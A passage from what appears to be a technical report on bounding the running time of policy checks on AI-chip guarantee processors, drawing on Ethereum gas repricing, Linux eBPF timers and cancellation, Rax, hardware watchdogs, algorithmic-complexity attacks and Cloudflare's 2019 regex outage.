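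Fusaka also changed modular exponentiation, a built-in function that raises a number to a power and returns the remainder after a division. Programs use it to check certain signatures. Nethermind, which develops node software, filled test blocks with thousands of these calculations on large numbers and found that the calculations' running time grew faster than their price. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) says the upgrade tripled the general price, raised the minimum and limited the size of the inputs. In *EIP-7883*, Sobczak, Moraczyński and Maceo (2025) wanted the function to process gas at least as fast as signature recovery in every case, so that it would no longer be the bottleneck in a block.

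The new formula still doesn't match the running time exactly. In the online discussion of *EIP-7883*, a developer reported measurements for inputs at the edge of the new minimum price of 500 gas. Speeds ranged from 65 to 165 million gas per second depending on the lengths of the numbers, so calls charged the same 500 gas took from 3 to 7.6 µs. This error is modest compared with earlier ones, and a safety margin could easily cover it.

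Developers have since tested the other calculation instructions. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *New gas cost proposal for EIP-7904* (2026) sets out a simple rule for new prices:

price = target speed × longest measured time

With a target of 60 million gas per second, an instruction that takes 0.5 µs would be priced at 30 gas. The measured time is an estimate for the slowest of the major node programs, whose speeds can differ a lot. In Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904*, one instruction for multiplication with remainder ran at 20.6 million gas per second on the slowest program and at 57 million on the next slowest.

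In the end, none of these prices needed to change. Silva and Dietrichs report that all the calculation instructions they examined reached 100 million gas per second at existing prices after developers made the node software run more work in parallel. The price increases planned for Glamsterdam are for reading and storing data. For example, the price of filling an empty storage location would rise from 20,000 to 97,920 gas, to keep the record from growing too fast as blocks get larger. Developers have scheduled the upgrade for a test network on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

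Glamsterdam may also close a gap in how blocks count gas. Ethereum refunds some gas to programs that delete stored data, and blocks have counted only the gas left after refunds. ChainSecurity describes how these refunds could let a block fit about 15 million gas of attack code, compared with 10 million in the transactions it tested. The proposed change would count gas before refunds. A policy engine should do the same, because the work still takes time even if some of its budget is refunded.

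### Calibrating a chip

Pricing instructions would be easier for a chip manufacturer than for Ethereum's developers, who set one list of prices for many kinds of computers running several programs. Guarantee processors of the same model would have identical cores, memory and firmware. On a simple core with its own small memory, an addition takes the same number of cycles every time, and its price could equal that number.

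Reading the accelerator's memory is harder to price. Suppose each read takes 500 ns to start and then transfers data at 100 GB/s. Reading 1 MB in one go takes about 10 µs, but reading it one byte at a time takes half a second, nearly 50,000 times as long. A price per byte would charge the same for both. At one unit per nanosecond, the engine should charge 500 units for each read plus one unit for every 100 bytes.

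Even that price could be too low when the accelerator is busy. If heavy use of the memory raised the starting time to 5 µs, each unit would cover up to ten times as much time, and the accelerator's owner could cause this by running a suitable workload. The manufacturer could charge 5,000 units for every read, but this would waste most of the budget when the memory is idle. It could also reserve some memory bandwidth for the policy engine, which would make a lower price safe.

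Caches raise a similar problem. A chip could follow Ethereum and charge less for repeated reads, but only if the data is certain to be in fast memory when it is read again. Copying the data into the engine's private memory at the first read would guarantee this, if there is enough room.

The price of a cryptographic instruction should rise with the length of its input, up to a fixed maximum, and cover the longest wait for any circuit that policies share with the accelerator's network traffic. If the chip halves its clock speed when it overheats, every calculation takes twice as long.

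Each new generation of chips would need its own measurements because memory and cryptographic circuits change at different rates. Ethereum has a comparable problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let nodes confirm a block's results without running its programs. Producing such a proof involves different work from running the block. The Ethereum Foundation calculates that proving a 60-million-gas block in eight seconds requires 7.5 million gas per second for every kind of block, and its researchers are measuring which operations are too slow for that. If a rule must run out of budget at the same point on old and new chips, both need the same prices, and the generation with the largest τ limits the shared budget.

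A manufacturer could calibrate the prices in four steps:

1. Time every instruction and helper under the slowest conditions possible, with empty caches, full tables, the largest permitted inputs, the lowest clock speed and an accelerator that is using as much memory bandwidth as it can. Set each price in proportion to the longest time.
2. Search for the programs that take the most time per unit, using a method like Perez and Livshits's. The search should vary the accelerator's workload along with the program, since the worst case may depend on both.
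3. When the search finds a program that is slower than the prices allow, correct the price, limit the input or change the hardware, and then search again.
4. Set the budget from the slowest rate that remains, with a safety margin.

If a check may take D seconds, the slowest program found takes τ′ seconds per unit, and the margin is m, the budget is

G = D / (m × τ′)

For a limit of 0.84 ms, a slowest rate of 3 ns per unit and a margin of 2, the budget is 140,000 units. A typical rule that takes 1 ns per unit would use this up in 0.14 ms, a sixth of the time allowed. Typical rules get less time than the limit would permit so that the guarantee also covers unusual rules.

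The size of the margin should depend on how thorough the search for slow programs was. Perez and Livshits's first random programs were 16 times slower than typical transactions, and further searching found programs almost 12 times slower than those. A manufacturer that had stopped after the random programs and added a tenfold margin would still have set the budget too high.

No search can prove that it has found the slowest program, so τ′ is only a lower bound on τ. Tools that calculate worst-case execution time give an upper bound, and on a simple core a manufacturer could use both methods. If the search finds a program that exceeds this upper bound, the tool's model of the processor is wrong. Unless the hardware limits how long each read from shared accelerator memory can wait, it may be impossible to calculate an upper bound for those reads, and the guarantee then depends on the safety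 margin.

Manufacturers could also pay outsiders to find slow programs, as the Ethereum Foundation did. They would need a way to respond quickly when somebody finds one that affects chips already in use. Lowering the budget is faster than correcting a price because it needs no new measurements, but it also stops legitimate rules that need most of their budget. Ethereum miners could accept smaller blocks for a few weeks in 2016, but an accelerator that can't run without a verdict might have to stop until the manufacturer corrects the price.

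## Timers and forced termination of a running check

A timer measures a check's running time directly, so it can stop a slow check even if somebody set a gas price too low. To stop a check, the engine must be able to take back control from the running program and clean up what the program leaves behind. Linux developers have worked on both for several years, and the clean-up has proved much harder.

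### From counting passes to reading the clock

Linux has an eBPF instruction called `may_goto`, which programmers place inside a loop. It normally does nothing, but it jumps out of the loop when the kernel wants the loop to end. The commit that introduced the instruction explains that the verifier treats such a loop much like one that uses a loop helper, so it doesn't have to work out how many passes the loop will make. With this instruction, the rule that adds up receipts would look like this:

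```
    while r is not START:
        may_goto done
        total = total + r.operations
        if total > limit:
            return DENY
        r = r.parent
done:
    return ALLOW
```

The first version of `may_goto` used a hidden counter. Each function call could make 8,388,608 (2²³) passes through its `may_goto` loops before they all ended. An empty loop used these up in 3 ms on an Intel server, but a loop that does real work on each pass can take far longer. The Linux kernel's *s390/bpf*, a later change for IBM mainframes, notes that the counter can't stop programs from running for a very long time.

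The counter ran out too soon for some programs, such as one that may repeat an almost empty loop many millions of times while it waits for another processor to release a lock. *Timed may_goto* (Dwivedi, 2025) therefore replaced the counter with a time limit of 250 ms. The kernel reads the clock only once every 65,535 passes, which adds very little overhead. In Dwivedi's test, an empty loop made 590 million passes in 250 ms, at 0.42 ns each, compared with 0.36 ns for the old version. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'bpf-next-6.15'* lists the timed version among the changes for Linux 6.15, and a further patch by Dwivedi reports each timeout to the program's error stream.

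Dwivedi says that a loop with a complicated body can run past the 250 ms limit. The patch first reads the clock after 65,535 passes, and that reading only records the starting time. The earliest it can end the loop is at the second reading, after 131,070 passes.

| Time per pass | Time until the loop ends |
|---|---|
| 0.42 ns (empty loop) | 0.25 s |
| 1 µs | 0.33 s |
| 1 ms | 2.2 minutes |
| 250 ms (calls a function that has its own timed loop) | 9 hours |

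The last row is possible because each function call starts a new clock. As with loop helpers, nesting multiplies the time.

A policy engine could keep the overrun small by starting the clock with the loop and reading it more often. If the limit is D, the engine reads the clock every k passes and a pass takes at most c, the loop takes at most

T ≤ D + k × c

If each pass of a loop takes at most 100 ns and the loop reads the timer every 100 passes, it could exceed its time limit by at most 10 µs. This bound still requires a maximum for c, the time per pass, including time spent in any helpers that the loop calls.

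Ending a loop early can also produce a wrong verdict. In the rule above, the jump to `done` leads straight to `return ALLOW`, even if the rule has added up only a tenth of the receipts. The rule's author would have to check after the loop that `r` is START. Stopping the whole program would be safer, because an unfinished rule couldn't return a verdict.

### What 250 ms means for an accelerator

An 800 Gb/s network card carries 100 GB/s, so 25 GB of traffic, or about six million 4,096-byte messages, can arrive during a 250 ms timeout. An interlock that held the traffic until the check timed out would need 25 GB of memory. If it let the traffic through instead, about 12% of the 217 GB that a large model can occupy on one GPU could leave before the timer stopped the check.

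The limit is also too long for less frequent checks. With 8.4-second training steps and a 1% allowance, all the checks in a step must share 84 ms, so a single 250 ms check would use about three times the allowance.

Linux's quarter-second limit is meant to keep a faulty program from freezing a server, and it is short enough for that. A check on each network message must finish in about 41 ns. A processor would need much of that time to respond to a timer, so a pipeline with a fixed number of stages suits these checks better. Timers are practical for checks on kernel launches, where the time available ranges from about 20 µs to several milliseconds, and for slower checks.

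### Epoch interruption

Wasmtime, the WebAssembly runtime with fuel metering, also has a time-based method called epoch interruption. The runtime keeps a shared number, the epoch, which the host software raises at regular intervals, for example every 10 ms. At the start of every function and on every pass through a loop, the compiler adds code that compares the epoch with the program's deadline. If the epoch has reached the deadline, the host takes over and can end or pause the program. This is faster than fuel metering because the program only reads a number and doesn't have to update one.

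A shorter interval makes the limit more precise. With a 10 ms interval, a program whose deadline is one interval away may get anything from almost no time to 10 ms, depending on when it started. A deadline two intervals away guarantees at least 10 ms but allows up to 20 ms. For a policy check with a limit of 0.84 ms, raising the epoch every 10 µs would reduce this uncertainty to about 1% of the limit.

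The program compares the numbers on every pass, so slow passes don't add up as they do with `may_goto`. But it doesn't compare them while it waits for a function provided by the host, so a slow one can still delay the stop.

A WebAssembly program is easier to stop than an eBPF program, which works on kernel data that can't be discarded. The WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can affect the rest of the system only through host functions, so the runtime can stop it halfway through a calculation and discard the whole block.

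### What a killed program leaves behind

Suppose two jobs share an allowance of computing time, and a policy moves 100 units from job A to job B. It takes a lock first so that no other program sees the table halfway through the change:

```
lock(table)
table[A] = table[A] - 100
table[B] = table[B] + 100
unlock(table)
```

If a timer kills the policy after the second line, the table stays locked, and every later check that needs it waits forever. The engine could release the lock, but the 100 units would be gone. A commenter on Alden's article about cancelable eBPF programs made this objection, saying that a permanently damaged data structure is much worse than a program that takes too long.

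Besides locks, a program can hold references, which prevent the kernel from deleting an object while the program is using it. If the program is killed before releasing its references, the kernel keeps those objects in memory indefinitely. Alden counts 39 pairs of functions in Linux 6.13 for acquiring and releasing such resources, not including the older helpers.

The kernel also needs a result from the program. Dwivedi notes that eBPF programs can influence what the kernel does next, so "crashing" one also affects the kernel. For instance, killing a network filter before it finishes leaves the kernel without a decision on whether to accept the packet.

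### Exceptions and landing pads

One way to clean up is to stop programs only at fixed points. In Dwivedi's earlier work, which Deng summarises, the verifier prepares a table of the resources a program holds at each of these cancellation points. When the kernel stops the program there, it goes back through the chain of function calls and releases what each function holds. This adds no overhead while the program runs normally.

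Linux implemented part of this idea as exceptions, which let a program end itself when it detects an error. But Sahu and Williams pointed out in 2023 that the kernel couldn't release the program's resources automatically. In February 2025, Dwivedi wrote that the feature was still incomplete and little used, and suggested dropping it if another method worked. Deng replied that exceptions would remain useful even with a timer, because they would let a program stop itself, while a timer stops a program that is out of control.

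Starovoitov objected more generally that adding new exits to a program is tricky and error-prone. A bug fixed in May 2026 supports this. A program could hold a lock while calling a function that might throw an exception, and the verifier checked only what happened if the function returned normally (Linux kernel, 2026). The bug dated back to the original exceptions code.

Kernel developers still kept working on the idea. In early December 2026, Starovoitov merged a series of changes called "cancellations" into *bpf-next*, the Linux kernel's development tree for eBPF. Cancellations use landing pads, which are places in a function where a cancelled program goes to release the resources that function holds. The verifier checks for resources that a landing pad would fail to release. Starovoitov also removed the code that let exceptions walk back through the chain of calls.

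With these changes, the kernel cancels a program when the time allowed by its own `may_goto` runs out, instead of only ending its loop. Several of the changes define what happens when a cancelled program leaves no answer. A cancelled program that controls network congestion returns values that the network code can accept, and the kernel treats a cancelled scheduler program as a scheduler error. No released kernel includes these changes yet, so there is little experience of how well they work.

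### Tracking resources while the program runs

Deng's February 2025 proposal keeps a list of the resources each program holds. Whenever a program acquires or releases a resource, it first calls a small piece of code that updates the list. If a timer has to kill the program, the kernel goes through the list and calls the matching release function for each entry.

Deng designed this to add little overhead. The verifier works out the largest number of resources a program can hold at once, so the kernel can reserve enough memory before the program starts. Deng expected this number to stay below 15 in most cases. The kernel records a resource's type by searching a sorted table of at most about 100 functions that acquire resources. The search takes no more than seven steps.

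The list could also support a separate limit on how long a program holds a particular resource, which a limit on total running time can't provide. For example, a program might be allowed to run for a second but to hold a certain lock for only a few microseconds.

Deng's patches were a proof of concept. They didn't include the timer or cover the older helpers, which lack the labels that mark functions as acquiring or releasing resources. Deng described the method as a stopgap until the verifier could do the same job without slowing programs down. Starovoitov recommended a different approach that needs no list, and Deng agreed to try it.

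### Running quickly to the exit

The approach Starovoitov recommended came from a 2023 talk by Sahu, in *LPC BPF termination*. It uses the program's own clean-up code. The verifier accepts a program only if it releases everything it acquires on every path. A program that reaches its normal exit has therefore already cleaned up, and the kernel only has to get it there quickly.

In the version Sahu and Chintamaneni posted in April 2025, the kernel keeps a second copy of the program in which short substitutes, called stubs, replace the slow functions. When a program runs too long, the kernel switches it to the same place in the copy. There, functions that acquire resources or look something up return an empty result, and loop helpers stop early. The verifier has already checked that the program can handle these results. Functions that release resources work as before.

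In the two-job example, the program would add the 100 units to job B, release the lock and exit, so the table would be correct. The other two methods guarantee this only if someone writes code to complete or undo the change.

Dwivedi raised several objections to the design:

- Kernel developers would need to write a stub for every new function that acquires a resource, just as they would have to add it to a clean-up table.
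- Someone can attach a second eBPF program to a kernel function that the first one calls. If that function has no stub, the second program can stall the first on its way to the exit.
- Programs can start each other in a chain. If 32 programs each run until their timer expires, the total is 32 times the limit. With a limit of 250 ms, that is 8 seconds.
- Replacing every function with a stub would not solve this, because some functions make changes that the rest of the program relies on.

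Dwivedi also argued that developers should keep the clean-up method separate from the decision about when to stop a program, since any timer can work with any clean-up method. He wanted the kernel to stop slow programs automatically, whereas Sahu and Chintamaneni had added a command for administrators to stop them.

Another possible weakness is that the stubs shorten loops that use helpers but not ordinary loops, which take just as long in the copy. This would matter more if scalar evolution let the verifier accept very long loops. The code that Starovoitov merged in December 2026 uses landing pads, so the stub design looks unlikely to become Linux's standard method.

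If the kernel switches only a single run to the copy, stopping that check doesn't affect any others. Deng considered changing the program's code directly, which would be simpler but would affect every processor running the program. Dwivedi thought the right choice depended on the cause. He preferred to end only the current run when a program failed one of its own tests, but to remove a program that accessed invalid memory, because it was clearly broken. On a chip, a single oversized input can cause a timeout, so removing the whole policy would often be an overreaction.

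Dwivedi is also working on letting eBPF programs pause and resume later, which he discussed in a talk at a kernel summit in 2026 (LWN, *Suspending and resuming BPF programs*). At present, an eBPF program must run to the end once it starts. The work is still experimental and mainly aims to make long-running tasks easier to write.

### Proof at load time or checks at run time

These proposals reflect a disagreement about how much the verifier should do. eBPF's developers have generally preferred to prove a program safe before it runs, so that runtime checks don't slow it down. That is a strong argument for programs that handle millions of packets a second. A program that the verifier rejects also never runs, so it can't leave anything half finished.

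Linux kernel developers are still putting a lot of work into this approach. In February 2026, they turned down a proposal to use hardware to keep eBPF programs out of memory they shouldn't access, according to LWN's *Weekly Edition for February 26, 2026*. In late November, they merged dozens of changes to the verifier's scalar evolution, the loop analysis that Zingerman had presented as a prototype.

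In 2023, by contrast, Jia and colleagues argued that the kernel's verifier has become too complex to trust, rejects too many safe programs and still can't guarantee short running times, as they showed with a program that ran for 800 seconds. They proposed writing kernel programs in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and using timers to handle what the compiler can't check. A trusted compiler would sign each program, and the kernel would only check the signature.

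Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe a working system of this kind, Rax (also known as Rex), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax*. They first looked at 72 changes that developers of three eBPF projects had made because of the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that had exceeded the verifier's limits.

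Rax uses one hardware timer per processor. When the timer goes off, it interrupts the running program and compares the program's start time with the current time. If the program has run too long, the timer's code changes the address where the program will resume to that of a clean-up routine, which releases everything on a resource list similar to Deng's. If the program is inside a helper, Rax sets a flag and waits for the helper to finish, because stopping it halfway could damage the kernel's records.

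| Test | eBPF | Rax |
|---|---|---|
| Empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
| Acquiring and releasing a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |
| Cache for a data store, 8 processors | 1.92 million requests/s | 1.98 million requests/s |
| Length of the cache program | 513 lines of C in seven programs | 326 lines of Rust |

The timer adds almost nothing to an empty program. Recording a lock takes about 50 ns, which is noticeable in a program that does little else. In the cache, the larger test, Rax was slightly faster overall, partly because its version didn't have to be split into several programs that pass data to each other.

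These results largely answer the objection that run-time checks are too slow, at least for programs like the cache. But they measure the overhead of being ready to stop a program, not how long it takes to stop one. Rax's limit is also very long. Jia, Qin and colleagues use the time after which Linux reports a stalled processor, normally 21 seconds, as both the limit and the interval between timer interrupts. A program that starts just after one interrupt hasn't quite reached the limit at the next, so it can run for almost 42 seconds. A slow helper can extend this.

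Rax also depends on the Rust compiler, which the researchers acknowledge is larger than the eBPF verifier. Like eBPF today, Rax is designed to catch mistakes, not to stop malicious programmers, so a chip that might receive a hostile rule needs stronger protection than either offers. Rax removes a program that exceeds its limit, along with any others that share its data tables. If a chip did the same, an owner could remove a rule by making it time out.

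The two approaches have started to converge. Linux's new cancellation code stops programs at run time, but it relies on the verifier to check that the clean-up is complete. A policy engine would probably also benefit from both, because load-time analysis can reject a rule before it delays anyone, and a timer can stop a rule that the analysis wrongly accepted.

### A policy that a timer can safely reset

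A chip designer can avoid most of the clean-up problem by allowing only policies that leave nothing to clean up. In Deng's design, killing a program is simple if its list of resources is empty. The list would always be empty for a policy that takes no locks, holds no references and writes only to scratch memory, a small private area for temporary data.

Such a check could work as follows:

1. A fixed circuit copies the request and the necessary data into scratch memory, so that the data can't change during the check.
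2. The circuit loads a countdown timer, called a hardware watchdog, with the time allowed and starts the policy.
3. If the policy finishes in time, the circuit reads its verdict and stops the timer.
4. If the timer reaches zero first, the circuit resets the policy's processor, clears the scratch memory and reports that the check returned no verdict.

The circuit should accept a verdict only after the policy has finished. Otherwise, a policy that writes "allow" at the start and updates it later could be stopped before the update, leaving "allow" as the verdict. If the policy finishes in the same clock cycle in which the timer runs out, the circuit has to send a single outcome to every part of the chip.

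A reset like this takes a short, predictable time. Clearing 64 KB at 8 bytes per cycle takes 8,192 cycles, or about 8 µs at 1 GHz. If the whole check may take 0.84 ms, the designer could set the timer to 0.83 ms, leaving 10 µs for the reset. Clearing the memory also keeps the next policy from reading confidential data that the last one left behind.

Policies must not be able to restart the timer. With many ordinary watchdog timers, the running program restarts the timer regularly to show that it is still working. A policy stuck in a loop could keep restarting the timer if the loop happened to contain the restart instruction, and a hostile author could put it there on purpose. The timer also needs a clock that the accelerator's owner can't slow down. If it shares a clock with the policy's processor, halving the clock speed doubles the real time a check can take.

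Helpers can still cause errors. Suppose a policy sends a signature to a helper circuit to be checked, and the timer resets the policy before the result arrives. The next policy might send a different signature and receive the old result. To prevent this, the engine could number every evaluation, attach the number to each request and ignore any result with an old number. The circuit might still be busy with the old request for up to 0.1 ms, so the next check has to allow for that wait.

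The reset must not erase everything. Some information has to be kept in memory that policies can't write to:

| What must survive | What could happen if it were lost |
|---|---|
| The installed policy and its tables | The next check would have no rule to apply |
| The tally of operations | The owner could exceed a computing limit |
| The licence's expiry date, the clock and the minimum rule version | The owner could use an expired licence or go back to older rules |
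| Decryption keys already granted | Approved transfers would stop |
| The request that is waiting for a verdict | The accelerator could wait forever |
| Checking time already used in this training step | Every timeout would give the owner a new allowance |
| A record of the timeout | Nobody could find out which rule was slow, or how often |

A fixed routine, like the one that sends keys, could move the 100 units between two jobs after the policy returns its verdict. The timer would not interrupt that routine, so the manufacturer would have to calculate its maximum running time before selling the chip.

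To pause a long check for an urgent one, the circuit would save the scratch memory and the processor's registers instead of clearing them, and restore them afterwards. Saving and restoring 64 KB would take about 16 µs in total. The engine would still need a limit on the long check's total time, because a check that can always continue later might never end.

The timer can also work alongside gas. The engine would stop a rule when it uses up its gas budget, so that an inspector can reproduce the result. It would set the timer slightly above the longest time that the full budget should take. The timer would then go off only if an operation was assigned too little gas or the hardware was slower than expected, and each time the manufacturer would know which rule to examine.

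## Costly inputs, stacked rules and checks that return no verdict

Even when a budget and a timer limit every check, an owner can supply inputs that use up the budget. Several rules together can also take more time than the workload allows. In either case, the chip may have to act without a verdict.

### Inputs chosen to be slow

Many programs are fast on ordinary inputs but extremely slow on a few unusual ones. In an algorithmic-complexity attack, an attacker deliberately sends the slow inputs. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how well this works against hash tables, which programs use to look things up quickly. A hash table spreads its entries over many numbered buckets and calculates each entry's bucket from the entry itself. A search only has to look through one bucket, which normally holds very few entries.

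If every entry lands in the same bucket, the program has to compare each new entry with all the earlier ones. Adding n entries then takes

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. The programming language Perl used a fixed, public formula to choose buckets. With about an hour of computing, Crosby and Wallach found roughly 100,000 short strings that all shared a bucket. Adding 90,000 of them took almost two hours. A version of Perl with a different formula handled the same strings in under two seconds.

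They also attacked Bro, a program that watches networks for intrusions. Packets they chose for the attack cut Bro's speed from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. Sending these packets at 16 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem, made Bro miss 71% of the traffic.

A policy engine could have the same weakness. In Petrie and Aarne's operation counter, each piece of unexplained outside data adds an entry with a 32-byte hash, and the owner chooses the data. If the engine used part of that hash to pick one of a million buckets, an owner would need about a million attempts to find each piece of data that lands in the same bucket. Finding 10,000 pieces would take ten billion attempts, which is little work for an AI chip. Adding the 10,000 entries would take 50 million comparisons. At 10 cycles per comparison and 1 GHz, that is half a second, compared with about 0.1 ms for ordinary data.

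Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, in which the program picks its formula at random from a large family when it starts. An attacker who doesn't know the choice can't work out which inputs will collide. In their tests on data from main memory, a universal hash function processed 33 MB a second, compared with 50 MB for the simplest formula in use. On a chip, the random choice would also make the same check take a different number of steps on different devices, so an inspector would need the device's formula to repeat it. A sorted table avoids this. Finding one entry among a million takes at most 20 comparisons, whatever the entries are, although adding one takes longer unless the engine uses a balanced tree.

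Another remedy is to stop the search early. One DNS server that Crosby and Wallach examined stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the item as absent. This is harmless for a cache, because the server fetches the item again. In a policy check, it could produce a wrong verdict by denying an item that is on an allow-list or permitting a destination that is on a list of forbidden ones. A search that stops early should therefore report that it reached no answer.

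Searching text for patterns can be even slower. *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) studies Snort, an intrusion detector whose rules often require several patterns to appear in a packet in a certain order. If a later pattern is missing, Snort backtracks, trying the next place where an earlier pattern appears and repeating the rest of the search.

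In their example, a rule has five patterns, and the packet contains everything except the last one. If each of the other parts appears m times, Snort performs

1 + 2m + m² + m³

searches before it gives up. That is 43 searches for m = 3 and about 128,000 for m = 50. On real rules, the worst packets took up to 1.5 million times as long as ordinary ones, and one such packet every three seconds was enough to disable the detector permanently. About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree.

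Smith and colleagues fixed this by making Snort record which searches had failed from which positions, so it never repeated one. In the example, this reduces the number of searches to 1 + 4m, or 201 for m = 50. Attack packets then took at most about ten times as long to process as ordinary ones, and the rules still detected the same intrusions.

They also considered aborting slow searches, as other researchers had proposed, but objected that each abort leaves a gap in detection. A policy engine's budget has the same drawback. With a budget, an input that would have delayed the accelerator for an hour reliably prevents a verdict instead, which may be what the sender wants.

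### The rule that stopped Cloudflare

A badly written rule can overload a system even without an attacker. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 2 July 2019, one new filtering rule used up the processors that handled web traffic on its servers worldwide. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that the company lost about 80% of its traffic and that the outage lasted 27 minutes.

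The rule contained a pattern that amounts to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The first two parts overlap, so the software could divide the same text between them in many ways, and it tried them one after another. Graham-Cumming counts the steps needed to match the text `x=` followed by n more letters. The published counts are 23 steps for one letter, 33 for two, 45 for three and 555 for twenty, which fit the formula

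n² + 7n + 15

By that formula, 10,000 letters would need about 100 million steps.

An engineer deployed the rule at 13:42. The first alert came three minutes later, and Cloudflare staff initially suspected an attack. At 14:00 they identified the filter as the cause and decided to switch it off everywhere. But the outage had cut them off from their control panel, and they had rarely practised the workaround. They switched the filter off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. They turned it back on at 14:52, after testing a fix in one city.

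Several safeguards had failed. The rule was meant to run in a trial mode that blocks nothing, but the servers still had to execute it. Automated tests had checked whether the rules blocked the right requests, but not how much processor time they took. A few weeks earlier, a Cloudflare engineer working to make the filter faster had mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use by such patterns.

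Cloudflare restored that protection, had staff inspect all 3,868 rules by hand, and added running-time measurements to its tests. It also planned to move to a pattern-matching engine with a guaranteed maximum running time. Such engines read the text once and track every position in the pattern that could match so far, so the work grows at most in proportion to the length of the pattern times the length of the text. A policy language for chips should offer only this kind of pattern search.

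To catch a removed safeguard before releasing any new firmware, a chip manufacturer could also install a rule that never ends and confirm that the engine still stops it. The routine for removing a rule should work even when every policy check is failing, so that the rule engineers are trying to remove cannot lock them out.

### Ten rules that each stay within budget

Suppose a chip has 0.84 ms to make a decision and runs ten rules, each limited to 0.2 ms. Every rule can stay within its limit and the decision can still take 2 ms.

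A shared limit of 0.84 ms would cap the total time, but early rules could use it up before later ones run. If the first four rules use their full budgets, the fifth has 0.04 ms left and the last five have none. An owner could therefore avoid the tenth rule by using inputs that slow down the first four.

Reserved shares prevent this. The engine sets aside enough time for each rule's longest run, and no other rule can use it. Before installing a new rule, the engine adds up all the reservations and refuses the rule if they no longer fit, which is known as an admission test. If rule i takes at most Cᵢ and runs at most nᵢ times per training step, the rules fit within a limit D when

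n₁C₁ + n₂C₂ + … + n_mC_m ≤ D

The example below uses the earlier limit of 84 ms per training step. Each maximum run time includes 10 µs to reset the processor after a timeout.

| Rule | Longest run | Runs per step | Reserved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the allow-list | 22 µs | 1,000 | 22 ms |
| Compare tallies from 100,000 sources | 1.01 ms | 30 | 30.3 ms |
| Check the signature on a receipt | 0.11 ms | 200 | 22 ms |
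| Total | | 1,230 | 74.3 ms |

This leaves 9.7 ms. A new rule that takes up to 50 µs and runs 150 times per step would need up to 7.5 ms, so the engine could accept it. If the rule ran 200 times per step, it would need up to 10 ms and the engine would refuse it.

Existing software has partial versions of this test. SUSE's tool for checking Kubernetes requests allows each policy its own time limit, and SUSE's *policy evaluation timeout* explains that the software rejects a limit longer than the one Kubernetes sets for the whole request. When ten rules run in sequence, the engine has to compare the sum of their limits with the limit for the whole request, not just each limit separately.

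The number of times a check runs also needs an enforced maximum, because it depends on the workload. If a customer launches 2,000 transfers in a step that has room for 1,000, the rest should wait for the next step, so that the delay falls on the customer who caused it. A hostile rule author could misuse the test to block other authors' rules by installing a useless rule that reserves all the remaining time. The authorised parties could prevent this by agreeing on a maximum share of the time for each author.

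Reserved time goes unused when a rule finishes early, as most do. The engine could use that time to run checks with no urgent deadline, such as a search through an old log, and interrupt them when a rule needs its reserved time.

Even when all the rules fit within a step, an urgent check can be late. If rules run one at a time, a launch check that arrives just after a tally comparison starts waits about 1 ms. In the inference tests described earlier, a check had only about 20 µs. Saving the comparison's memory so it can be paused would take 8 µs, leaving 12 µs, just enough for an allow-list search of 1,000 entries without its reset. A second core for urgent checks would remove the wait.

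### A processor of its own

The admission test relies on each rule's longest run, and that figure is only valid if other programs can't slow the rule down. This is a further reason to give policies a separate core and private memory. Every part that the core shares with the accelerator brings back some interference, usually in both directions:

| Shared part | How the workload could slow a policy | How a policy could slow the workload |
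|---|---|---|
| Processor core | Keeping the core busy | Running until the timer stops it |
| Cache | Pushing out the policy's data | Pushing out the workload's data |
| Accelerator memory | Using all the bandwidth | Reading very large areas |
| Encryption circuit | Sending many small messages | Encrypting or decrypting large amounts of data |
| Power and cooling | Heating the chip until its clock slows down | Very little, if the core is small |

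Many rules have to read the accelerator's memory, so policy checks can't be fully separated from the workload. A cap on those reads protects the workload. For retrofitted designs, Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the memory over PCIe, which carries 128 GB/s. With a cap of 1% of that bandwidth, a policy could read 10 MB in about 8 ms, but copying the 217 GB that a large model can take up on one GPU would take almost three minutes. To protect the policy as well, the memory controller would have to reserve that 1% for it.

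Separate hardware takes longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne list several processors that manufacturers could reprogram instead, including the 10 to 40 small control cores reportedly found on each Nvidia GPU. Some of those cores already handle communication with the host computer, so a policy that hung on one of them might cut the GPU off from its host. A server's plug-in management module would be easier to replace. It isn't on the main data path, so a slow check there wouldn't hold up data by itself, but for the same reason an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

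Some designs would use several guarantee processors because the parties don't trust each other's hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers two processors from rival blocs and a device that locks down if their outputs differ. A timeout on either processor could then stop the accelerator. If each times out independently with probability p, the chance of a lockdown is about 2p. Petrie and Aarne also mention three processors that decide by a two-thirds vote, which would fail only if at least two timed out, with a probability of about 3p². If p is one in a million, the chance of failure is about two in a million with two processors and three in a trillion with three. The third processor helps much less against an input that takes too long to check, because such an input would probably make all three time out together.

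### What to do without a verdict

When a check returns no verdict, blocking the work (failing closed) rewards anyone who wants the chip to stop. Letting it proceed (failing open) rewards anyone who wants to avoid the rule. The other possible responses divide the gains differently:

| Response | Who gains from causing a timeout | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | A hostile rule author, or a customer who wants to disrupt others | Blocking only the request in question |
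| Fail open | An owner or customer who wants to avoid the rule | Very little, if the act can't be undone |
| Keep the last verdict | Whoever prefers the previous answer | Reusing it only for the same request, for a short time |
| Throttle the accelerator | A saboteur gains most of a stop, and an owner gets some unchecked work | A lower speed and a time limit, though a lower speed helps the saboteur |
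| Continue and finish the check later | An owner who can use the work before the check ends | Holding back the results and capping the delay |

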